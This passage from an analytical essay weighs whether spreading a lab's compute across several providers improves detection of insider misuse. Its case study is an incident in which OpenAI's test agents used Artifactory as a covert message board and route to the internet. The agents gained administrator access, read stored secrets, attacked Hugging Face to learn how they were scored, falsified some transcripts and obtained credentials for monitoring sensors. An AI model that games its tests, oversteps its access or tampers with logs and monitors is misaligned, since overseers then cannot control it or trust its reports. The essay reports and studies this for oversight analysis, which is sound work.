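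Musk later gave a commercial reason for wanting the chips back. He said SpaceX might need them if compute became "super tight", though it would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX's filing listed the 90-day exit for both companies but not the six-month lease he described. A provider's owner could present a commercial decision as a safety measure, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

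The best argument for splitting the work across providers is that it makes a lab less dependent on any one of them. Whoever ran a lab's only provider would have great power over the lab, and might want to use its models for the purposes that outside oversight is supposed to prevent. With five providers, a lab could refuse an improper demand from one and keep most of its chips. However, insiders at the lab could use the same independence to ignore a provider that was right to object.

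### Whether more providers would mean more chances to catch a project

Five providers employ more people who might raise an alarm than one does. But if the project runs entirely at one of them, staff at the other four can't notice it.

More observers help only if the project runs at several providers. Suppose all five host part of it and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is

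1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If five providers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing insider misuse, the chance that at least one would notice it would be about 41 per cent. A sole provider would need a 41 per cent chance to do as well. But each of the five might assume that another provider, perhaps one with a larger share of the lab's work, was already watching. If that halved each one's chance of noticing, the combined chance would fall to about 23 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how five inattentive providers could easily do worse than one attentive provider.

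The calculation also assumes that each provider's failure to detect misuse is independent of the others'. It may not be, because the providers take similar measurements and may miss the same things. If none of them can tell a lab's internal use of a model from customer traffic, five providers are no more likely to detect the misuse than one.

Even a sole provider may be a weak check on insider misuse. Microsoft, for example, acted on the Israeli military's use of its cloud only after journalists had told it what to look for. If a sole provider would probably have missed the project, splitting the work among several removes little protection. But no single company could then supply a complete record, which could matter a great deal once someone had a specific suspicion.

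### Who noticed OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face. The incident provides some evidence about who notices unauthorized activity on a lab's computers.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages, as a message board and a route to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them.

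OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The table combines its account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who or what raised the alarm | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The agents continued to use Artifactory this way |
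| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then OpenAI's monitoring systems | Artifactory had failed, and agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection system | An intruder in its servers | Hugging Face cut off access, then disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
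| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. Three days later, the two companies compared findings. OpenAI had the credentials that its agents had taken, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. By combining their partial records, the companies identified the attacker within a day, but only after both knew that something was wrong.

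OpenAI credits no compute provider with detecting or reporting any of this. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report does not name the company that hosted this infrastructure or mention a warning from it. OpenAI could have omitted such a warning, but it names other companies that helped, including the security firm CrowdStrike. METR's investigation can't show whether a provider warned OpenAI, because its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

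On 9 July the agents took control of a program that a customer of another compute provider, Modal, was running on its cloud, and they later used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in a statement to Reuters quoted by Willison (2026) that the customer had let anyone on the internet use the program to run code, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. Neither that statement nor OpenAI's report mentions Modal raising an alarm. Since the customer had set up the program to run other people's code, the activity may not have looked unusual.

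### What the incident shows about insiders

A provider watching only chips and power would have had little to notice. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the attackers were a small part of an authorised test. They were also running inference, as expected. People noticed them because of their effects on networks, accounts and other software. The providers' apparent silence is therefore weak evidence about whether one of them would notice 20,000 chips switching to an unauthorised training run.

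The incident shows that one organisation can hold the relevant records and still fail to connect them. A team at OpenAI saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance, and it took until 20 July to link the agents to the attack. A sole cloud provider is also a large organisation whose teams might each see part of a problem.

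Outsiders found activity that OpenAI had missed. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described. In another case involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff realised its agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered the activity.

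This supports the argument for more observers, but Hugging Face and the outside researchers had different kinds of evidence from OpenAI's. Hugging Face could inspect the servers under attack, and the researchers found traces the agents had left elsewhere. Five cloud companies all measuring power and network traffic would not add the same variety.

The agents also tampered with records. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. But the agents did obtain credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Insiders with administrator rights might be able to interfere with a lab's internal monitoring too, though they would find it harder to alter a provider's meters.

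OpenAI's main improvement to detection is expanded monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions, which providers don't normally have access to. By OpenAI's own assessment after the fact, the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like most of the outside evaluations, this monitoring looks for misbehaving models rather than misuse by staff.

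Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so the people who answered the alarms had no reason to protect the attackers. They still let the test continue on 27 June after tracing the activity to an approved evaluation. Insiders could give their project an equally ordinary label, and a senior one might have authority over the staff who investigate. Hugging Face had a strong reason to investigate because someone had broken into its servers. But a private training run on chips that the lab already rents might harm no other company until the insiders used the model, leaving no victim to raise the alarm.
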